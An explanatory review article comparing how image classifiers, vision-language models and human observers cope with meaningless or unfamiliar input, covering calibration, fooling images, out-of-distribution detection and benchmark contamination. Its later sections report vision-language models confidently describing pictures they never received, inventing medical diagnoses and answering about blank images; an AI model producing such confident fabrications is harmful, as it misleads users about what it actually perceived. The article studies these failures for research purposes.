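# How machine learning models and human perception cope with nonsensical or unfamiliar input

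## What counts as nonsensical or out-of-distribution input?

Nonsensical input, such as microphone static, a silent recording or a blank image, contains nothing relevant to the task. Out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data a machine learning model learned from. Both cause problems because most models return an answer whatever they receive, and the answer to a blank image can look just like the answer to a clear photograph. People can recognise a friend through rain and follow speech over traffic, but they also sometimes hear their name in a noisy room when nobody has called it.

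Researchers compare models with humans by degrading the input and measuring how much each one's performance drops. The difference between the two drops is called the robustness gap. Measuring it requires terms from both machine learning and experimental psychology, but the machine learning term "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply in psychology.

### The training distribution

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from a training set, which is a collection of examples labeled with the right answers. Those examples are a sample from the training distribution, the wider pattern of which kinds of picture occur and how often. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) formally defines unfamiliar input as input whose probability of turning up as a training example is approximately zero. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for photographs,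 so in practice researchers judge by what the training set contains.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) points out that foxes, ducks and houses are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs, and so are dog breeds missing from the training pictures. Input far from the training data is fairly easy to detect, but input just outside it is hard to detect because it resembles what the model was trained on.

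An input can be unfamiliar in its content (semantic shift) or in its appearance (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it, and the second with a system used at night, when the categories are the usual ones but everything looks different. At night the system should still try to identify what is there, whereas for a new category, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) hold in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model should make no prediction.

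Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on what the model was trained on. For years, researchers tested robustness by adding blur or noise to pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection whose training set has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Models trained only on the clean pictures had never seen these distortions. Newer models are trained on images scraped from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures in one such collection, LAION-400M. Because models trained on it have already seen such pictures, the team designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that redraws it in short bent vertical lines. On a common measure of the distance between image collections, the new pictures are about 70 from the LAION images, compared with about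 40 for the older blur-and-noise test, but the measure has no threshold above which images count as OOD.

### Five kinds of bad input

A distorted signal still contains the information needed to identify what it shows. Examples include a photograph of a dog in fog and a picture with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) used shares of 10, 20 and 35 per cent in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*. Adults could still name most of the objects.

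A meaningless signal contains no answer to recover. A simple example is television static shown to an animal classifier. A more elaborate one is a fooling image, which people find meaningless but a model labels with high confidence. A distorted image gradually becomes meaningless as the distortion increases. When 95 per cent of the pixels in an image of a dog are randomly set to black or white, almost nothing of the dog remains.

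A signal is missing when it never reaches the model, as when someone asks a chatbot what a photograph shows but the upload has failed. A blank image is not a missing signal, because it still reaches the model as a grid of numbers. A pure image classifier cannot run without that grid, but a system that also accepts text can, and it may then answer from the wording of the question alone.

Inputs can contradict each other only when a system has at least two input channels, or modalities, such as a camera and a microphone. For example, a car's camera might show an empty road while its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, registers an obstacle ahead. Each reading may look normal by itself, and the conflict appears only when the system combines them. The right response depends on which sensor is at fault.

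An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog might make a classifier label it "toad". Yang and colleagues classify such inputs as covariate shift, along with changes of style, which is formally correct because the picture still shows a dog. But an adversarial perturbation, unlike fog, is designed to make the model fail, so average performance in fog is a poor guide to performance under attack.

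Experimenters use a perturbation budget to limit how much an attack can change an image. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single pixel value, however many values change. An L2 budget caps the change to the image as a whole, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack alters only two pixels of a greyscale image, by 3 and 4 brightness steps, its L-infinity size is 4 and its L2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5.

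### From scores to probabilities

Inside a classifier, the last stage of the calculation gives each class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For K classes with scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of class j is

p(j) = exp(s_j) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Here is a classifier with three classes and the scores 3, 1 and 0:

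| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.086 | 0.844 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.114 |
| Toad | 0 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| Total | | 23.804 | 1.000 |

If the input was static, cat, dog and toad would still share all the probability, because the formula has no option for "none of these". The formula makes the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes. The 0.844 is therefore the probability of a cat given that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a toad.

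The division also removes information about the overall level of the scores. If all three scores drop by 10, to −7, −9 and −10, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the overall level indicated that the picture showed no animal, that information is lost. Valdenegro-Toro describes one family of detection methods that uses the denominator of the formula, which still depends on that level.

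*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) attributes the high probability that a classifier gives some known class on an outlier to the rule that class probabilities must sum to one. The rule alone doesn't explain this, because a three-class classifier with equal scores would give each class only one third. With K classes, the rule guarantees that some known class will rank highest with a probability of at least 1/K, but a lopsided result on static comes from the scores the network has learned to produce. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives an example of known labels being assigned to unfamiliar but coherent pictures. Models with ImageNet's labels scattered microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, over many unrelated classes.

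An obvious fix is to add a class for OOD input. *Unified Classification and Rejection* proposes this, with the probabilities of the known classes and the OOD class together summing to one. The extra class is hard to train, however. Valdenegro-Toro objects that OOD input has almost endless variety, so a detector trained on one collection of odd pictures tends to fail on the next. Another option is to give each class its own independent yes-or-no probability, as designers do when a picture may have several correct labels. These probabilities need not sum to one, so they can all be low at once.

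### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence applies to a single answer, and for a classifier it usually means the largest softmax probability, which is 0.844 in the table. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers. A calibrated classifier is right in about 70 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 0.7.

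The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads. Three have confidence above 0.8, averaging about 0.87, but only two of these are right, so that bin is overconfident by 0.2. The error over all the bins is about 0.10.

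A model can be well calibrated and still classify poorly. In another of Pavlovic's examples, a data set contains seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its calibration error is zero because it is right 70% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish between the animals.

Calibration on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who corrupted test images at five levels of severity. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident as its accuracy fell, but calibration error grew with the severity of the corruption, on several data sets and for several methods of estimating uncertainty. Calibration in the ordinary sense hardly applies to images of static, because none of the answers the model can choose from is correct and the only appropriate confidence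 in each is zero.

Abstention means declining to answer because the input does not support an answer. In the simplest version, the system answers "unknown" if its largest softmax probability falls below a chosen threshold. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) describes this rule for systems that recognise places from their sound. A system can also pass the case to a person, as when a self-driving car hands control to its driver. Chatbots answer in free text, so they can also write that they received no picture.

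A confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the table's 0.844 whether the picture showed a cat or static. Valdenegro-Toro tested how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar input in an easy case, where a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing. The separation score was 0.97, meaning the network was more uncertain about a random item of clothing than about a random digit 97 times in 100. But it was almost certain about some of the clothes and unsure about some malformed digits, so any threshold would accept some clothing as digits and reject some real digits.

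### How experimenters measure perception in people

People can say "I have no idea" and look at a picture for as long as they like, which makes them hard to compare with a classifier. Laboratories therefore limit viewing time and use a standard method called forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) describes a typical trial. The observer looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds, sees the picture for 200 and a patch of noise for another 200, and then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle.

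The patch of noise is a mask. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) follows the interruption theory, which holds that the visual system processes images one after another, so a new image cuts short the processing of the last. Signals in the brain travel forward from the eye through successive visual areas, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. Standard image classifiers only pass signals forward. Showing a picture briefly and masking it soon after is supposed to limit people to something similar, but how well this works depends on timing. The 2015 experiment showed each picture for 25 milliseconds and started the mask 25 milliseconds after it disappeared, based on an estimate that feedback signals occur at roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds. By those figures, a picture shown for 200 milliseconds leaves time for some feedback,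 so the mask reduces the human advantage without removing it. Not every study tries to limit feedback. Li and colleagues gave their observers 2.5 seconds per picture, enough time to look around and think.

Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With 16 equally common categories it is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. With the three categories of *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) it is 33 per cent, so a score of 35 per cent would be well above chance with the 16 categories but barely above it with the three. Two observers at chance may also be responding in quite different ways. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that one network, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" to almost every picture under strong noise. If all 16 categories are equally common, always answering "bottle" gives 6.25 per cent accuracy,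 the same as random guessing.

To give models the same task, Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's softmax probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in each category, such as the hundred-odd breeds of dog, and took the category with the largest sum as its answer. Li and colleagues instructed chatbots that accept images to pick one of the 16 categories even if the picture was unrecognisable. Forced choice makes the comparison fair, but it also restricts people to a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show whether people or models would be better at saying that an image contains nothing recognisable.

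### What would be out of distribution for a person?

Whether an input is out-of-distribution for a model can in principle be checked by searching its training set, but a person has no fixed training set to search. Huber and colleagues tried to estimate how many images people have seen, to find out whether human robustness comes from the sheer amount of experience. They multiplied waking hours by the rate at which the eyes settle on new points, about 2.6 times a second in children of four to six and 3.4 in adults. If every fixation counts as a new image, a teenager of 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million. If the view changes only once a minute, the figure is far smaller, and the data don't establish which way of counting is right. A large count also doesn't mean the images were varied, since toddlers see a few objects over and over, and even an accurate count doesn't record what the images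 showed.

One way around this is to use distortions that people are unlikely to have seen. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their observers had no previous exposure to many of the exact manipulations in the experiment. They add that someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise everything at a carnival parade. The argument is plausible for the stranger manipulations but weaker for others, because anyone who has watched an untuned analogue television has seen something close to random noise, and short-sighted people regularly see blur.

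Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, conclude that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people as it stands, and they redefine it by how much harder a distorted picture is for human observers than a clean one. This added difficulty can be measured and unfamiliarity to a person cannot, but the two are different. Confetti may be new to an observer and cause no trouble, and a dark street is hard to see in even when the observer knows it well.

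## Why does an image classifier give a confident label to a meaningless picture?

When a classifier is 99 per cent confident that a meaningless picture shows a starfish, the confidence comes from the scores it has learned to compute, since softmax can also spread probability evenly across the classes. Training shapes those scores around whatever separates starfish from the other classes, such as orange against blue water, and a picture can have those colours without showing a starfish.

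### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the classic demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They searched for pictures that would get high confidence from two well-known networks: AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

The main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves pictures through random changes and selection. The algorithm stores the best picture so far for each class. At each step it copies a random stored picture, alters the copy slightly and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's stored picture, the copy replaces that picture. The algorithm never checks whether a picture looks like anything.

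The team ran the search on two kinds of picture. In the first, every pixel had its own value, starting from random noise, and a mutation changed some of the values. In the second, a small network of mathematical functions computed each pixel's colour from its position, so a single mutation could alter the whole picture and produce stripes, symmetry or repeated shapes.

| Network | Kind of picture | Generations | Median confidence |
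|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7 per cent. Its confidence on the patterns was about the same, but static mostly failed to get high confidence. The search found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

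The team also used gradient ascent, which replaces random changes with calculated ones. They started from the average of the ImageNet pictures plus a little noise. At each step, they calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, then shifted all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised that probability. They repeated this until confidence reached 99.99 per cent. Attackers use the same calculation to make adversarial perturbations, but they start from a real photograph.

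The researchers judged the pictures unrecognisable, though many made some sense to a viewer who knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence a little. That suggests its confidence depended more on local details than on how a whole object fits together. Some of these details fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, to about a fifth of the patterns evolved to fool GoogLeNet.

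Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving the fooling images a class of their own. They retrained LeNet with 6,000 of them, evolved new ones against the retrained network, added those to the training set, and repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. The images evolved against the fifteenth still had a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. Retraining worked much better on ImageNet, where one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. However, when the retrained network was shown 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator, it put 45 of them into the fooling class. It had learned the style of the pictures, so fooling images in a new style might well have fooled it.

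### Overinterpretation

Real photographs can produce the same effect as artificial, evolved patterns. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) described classifiers that found strong evidence for a class in parts of a photograph where people see nothing meaningful. The paper called this overinterpretation.

They found those parts by masking pixels, which means replacing them with the average value over all pictures. The procedure masks each pixel in turn, records the classifier's confidence, and restores the pixel. After trying them all, it permanently masks the pixel whose loss lowered confidence least, then repeats the process with the rest. The pixels that last longest matter most to the classifier's answer. A minimal set of pixels that keeps confidence above a chosen threshold, such as 99 per cent, is called a sufficient input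 subset. ImageNet pictures have too many pixels for this procedure, so the team used gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the average sufficient subset was under 5 per cent of the picture, or about 50 pixels. The team then kept only the top 5 per cent of pixels in every test picture. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8 per cent of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people classified 19.2 per cent of such remnants correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent.

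The remnants might have worked only because of a quirk in one trained network, so the team trained new networks on the remnants alone. These reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the remnants of the test pictures, which means the surviving pixels follow regularities that hold across the whole collection. But part of that accuracy may come from the selection, because the network that chose the pixels had access to the full picture, and the positions of the pixels it kept could reveal its answer. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5 per cent of each picture still reached about 51 per cent, five times the chance level, so even scattered pixels carry information about the class. Some of that information is probably colour, since a lot of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

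The ImageNet results are easier to interpret. In one picture of a pizza, the pixels sufficient for the classifier's label were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. If traffic lights in both sets usually stand against the sky, a network that relies on sky will usually label the traffic lights correctly. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected were cancerous. The rulers were also a useful clue in the test pictures, but they would be useless in a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler.

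Averaging several networks helped somewhat, as did randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. Both increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Blanking also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by about one percentage point.

### Far from the training data

High confidence can also come from the network's arithmetic, regardless of any patterns in the data. Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Which units output zero depends on the picture. This divides the possible inputs into regions where the same units stay at zero, and within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

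Multiplying every pixel value in a picture by larger and larger numbers moves the input in a straight line away from the all-black picture. Each region is convex, so the input cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on every score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.

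With two classes whose scores are 2a and a, where a increases along the ray, the probability of the first class is

p = exp(2a) / [exp(2a) + exp(a)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−a)]

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture scores of 2 and 1. Softmax then assigns the first class a probability of 0.73. If multiplying the pixel values by 5 raises the scores to 10 and 5, the probability rises to 0.993, because softmax depends on the difference between the scores, which has grown from 1 to 5. The picture is no more typical of the first class than it was before.

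Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves outward along almost every ray, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last linear region the ray enters. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays this. They also proved that a radial basis function network gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from its stored training examples, because its scores depend on the distance to those examples and fade to zero as that distance grows.

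The theorem does not apply directly to pictures, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which gives pixel values outside the range possible in a real image. When the researchers cut the values back to that range, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident about 99.9 per cent of the pictures. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves nearly nine in ten colour values at their maximum, so a typical picture would be mostly white with coloured specks.

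Other experiments found the opposite. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight data sets of images and text. As the input became less like the training data, the outputs usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10 per cent for each.

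One explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to the kinds of signal that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar input matches those signals less well, so its signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the constants that the network adds at each layer, which together approximate the best guess it could make without seeing the input.

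The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. The theorem concerns inputs that are made larger without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues rotated, blurred or added noise to pictures, or used sketches in place of photographs. The drift is also often incomplete. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 82.5 per cent on smoothed noise, lower than its 94.9 per cent on real test pictures but still far above 10 per cent.

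The drift has exceptions. Adversarial inputs moved the outputs further from the constant, possibly because the attack produces signals that match the network's weights unusually well. A network that estimated people's ages also moved away from the constant when the researchers added speckled noise to the faces. It predicted higher ages, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

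Fooling images are therefore not typical of meaningless pictures, but a search finds them easily. When Hein and colleagues started from noise and let an attack change each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence rose to 100 per cent on all four data sets they tried.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

If a classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar pictures, a confidence threshold should catch some of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives its top label. Their digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91 per cent on random noise, but a randomly chosen picture of a real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise picture about 90 times in 100. Researchers call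 this measure of separation the AUROC, and guessing would give 50 in 100.

Later detectors use more of what the network computes. Some use the raw scores, whose overall level softmax discards. Others use the features, the numbers in the layer just before the scores. One such detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from the average for the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. Researchers often test a detector by setting its threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, then counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

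In tests on 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on scores or softmax probabilities accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures on average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reports the tests, argues that small improvements cannot fix this. Low confidence means that no label scores well above the rest, which can happen when a familiar photograph shows several objects. Unfamiliar pictures can also receive high confidence, and these detectors found it almost impossible to tell photographs of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet pictures. Detectors that use the network's internal features have a similar weakness. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from its training classes with an AUROC of only 54, where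 50 is chance.

The results, however, vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar picture. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier. The best detector for each set wrongly accepted 1.2 per cent of a set of plant pictures, 21.2 per cent of a set of textures, and 65 per cent of a new set of 655 pictures that carry ImageNet labels by mistake, such as a small freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". Of the three sets, the textures are the closest to meaningless pictures. These figures are optimistic, because a user who does not know what pictures will turn up cannot choose the best detector for each set.

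The same team tested models that classify a picture by comparing it with written names. Such a model can also be given names for things outside the known classes, so that it can match the picture to one of them instead. The best system accepted 51 per cent of the 655 pictures as belonging to known classes when a language model wrote the extra names, but 6 per cent when the list included the correct names. The model could therefore tell the objects apart, but it needed the correct names in advance.

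Meaningless pictures are easier to prepare for, because engineers can generate noise for training. Hein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images. Its mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5 to 10 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on real pictures. An attack that altered noise images to raise the network's confidence still reached 98.5 per cent. When the team also trained on the highest-confidence pictures it could find near each noise image, that figure fell to 11.2 per cent. Neither method changed the network's confidence on real photographs of unfamiliar objects from another collection, which stayed at about 76 per cent.

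Training on unfamiliar photographs has the same limitation. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to give low-confidence labels to a large set of pictures from outside its categories. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on distorted or restyled pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent.

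Benchmarks can hide this limitation. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to examples of unfamiliar pictures. A detector that used all the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier scored an AUROC of 94.5 when the test pictures came from the same outside collection as the examples, but 74.7 when they came from a different collection. A simple detector fitted to no outside pictures scored 80.8, so the fitting had made detection worse on pictures from new collections. Like AlexNet after retraining, the fitted detector had learned to recognise particular kinds of picture.

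Detecting unfamiliar pictures is also a different task from catching mistakes on familiar ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that the maximum softmax probability is still the standard method for catching mistakes, and that feature-based detectors designed for unfamiliar pictures usually do this less well. The standard method can miss changes in a picture's features because it reduces everything the network has computed to one number. In a model with 768 features, small changes to the features affect that number in only one direction out of 768. Shin and Kim added a check on whether a picture's features resemble those of correctly classified training pictures with the same label. Softmax with this check did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual pictures.

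Another approach is to change the network's default output for unfamiliar pictures. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best choice for a network that has learned nothing from the picture. As the pictures became less familiar, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, and the networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers given the same pictures and rewards almost never abstained.

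## What do speech and vision-language models report when there is nothing to hear or see?

Many vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, describe a picture even when they haven't received one, and many speech recognisers transcribe sentences when nobody has spoken. An image classifier has to choose a label, but these models produce free text and so can decline. A vision-language model can reply that no picture arrived, and a speech recogniser can return an empty transcript.

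### Pictures nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details when describing an image it did receive.

The Phantom-0 test consists of 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The team sent the models only the text, with no hint that a picture was missing. GPT-5 judged each response, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

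The frontier models in the study, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Many of the descriptions were very specific. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd.

The wording of the request greatly affects how often models produce mirages. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The companies' own chat apps reported that a picture was missing more often than the same models did when accessed through an API. That advantage disappeared when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

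The team used the same false line to ask Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and the common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. The false line probably raised the number of diagnoses, but software could send the same kind of message if it lost an image before it reached the model.

The mirage rates also depend on the automated judge. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The smaller model caught nearly all the mirages, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were mirages by the human labels. The test included both wrong and blank pictures, and the judge also flagged accurate descriptions of the wrong pictures. That mistake cannot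 occur on Phantom-0, so the overcount there is probably smaller.

The newest models that Asadi and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and the rates they found may not hold for later ones. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) included some newer models, among them Kimi-K3 and Gemma 4, but used them to steer simulated vehicles. When Gemma 4 received a blank picture, it ordered the vehicle to stop on all 5,000 steps. Stopping is safe, but Gemma 4 also ordered a stop on 82 per cent of steps with real pictures, so it may have been stopping by default.

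### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six well-known benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the visuals. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These results are better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models' willingness to answer. The instructions for most of the benchmarks required the model to pick an answer, as in a forced-choice experiment. The percentages also include lucky guesses. If a model gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right with pictures and 50 per cent right by guessing without them, it keeps 71 per cent of its accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, a radiology set called VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

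Guessing does not fully explain how models answer questions correctly without the images. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, has five options per question, so guessing would give about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 44 per cent without the images and 61.5 per cent with them. The wording of a question can reveal its answer, and a model may have seen published questions during training. Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the instructions merely named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about those questions.

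Individual models also differ from the average. In another experiment in the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32 per cent) correctly without images, compared with 68.8 per cent with them. The images added about 37 percentage points, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from them.

The strongest evidence against a benchmark came from a small version of Qwen2.5 that processes only text. Researchers trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its training had exposed it to the collection's wording and answer patterns. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence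 that a model can read an X-ray, though the result doesn't mean that a computer can diagnose a patient without one.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of a missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, its accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses different cues when it proceeds as though it had an image. But they tested only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, which could have changed the answers. Either way, asking a model to guess can miss questions it can answer without the image.

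The team's solution, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without images. It removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. The models probably answered some of these correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 49 per cent of questions (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent even with the images, which is below chance. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without images, so their wording may point towards wrong answers. The new scores are useful for comparing the models, but they underestimate how well each one uses images.

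### Blank images

A blank picture is a different test, because the model does receive an image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, put 1,000 questions about everyday photographs to nine models with downloadable weights. They asked each question once with the right photograph and once with a black image of the same size.

Downloadable weights gave them access to the probabilities behind each reply. They first checked whether the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable. Then they measured how far it changed the probabilities of the words in the reply. Finally, they checked whether the model gave an answer or declined. These checks sort the responses into four modes:

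| Response mode | What happens with the black image | All nine models | Qwen3-VL-32B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | Sentences about a blank image hardly become more probable | 5.6% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Language shortcut | They do, but the reply's probabilities hardly change | 18.6% | 0.9% | 14.8% |
| Visual sycophancy | Both change, but the model still gives an answer | 28.1% | 0.9% | 71.8% |
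| Robust refusal | Both change, and the model declines or mentions the blank image | 47.8% | 98.0% | 8.1% |

"Sycophancy" is a slightly misleading name, since no user pressured the models. Across all four modes, Pixtral answered 91.0 per cent of the questions about black images, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1.1 per cent.

Models that were more accurate on real photographs tended to invent fewer answers, but the relationship was loose. Molmo2-4B answered 99 per cent of the black images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 46 per cent, although their accuracy was nearly the same, at 71 and 72 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. Visual sycophancy rose from 25.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1 per cent in the 72-billion-parameter version. It almost disappeared in the newer Qwen3-VL models. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training made the difference,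 but they could not separate the effect of those stages from that of other changes between the generations.

The share of visual sycophancy depends on the threshold that separates a small change in the reply's probabilities from a large one. Other reasonable thresholds gave shares between 14.7 and 35.8 per cent. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the figure of 75.9 per cent reported in an earlier version of the paper, which counted many explicit refusals as invented answers.

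### Registering a blank image and answering anyway

In all nine models, a simple classifier using the network's internal activations could distinguish black images from real ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Even Pixtral's activations therefore contain the information that the image is blank, but that information affects the reply only if it changes which words score highest.

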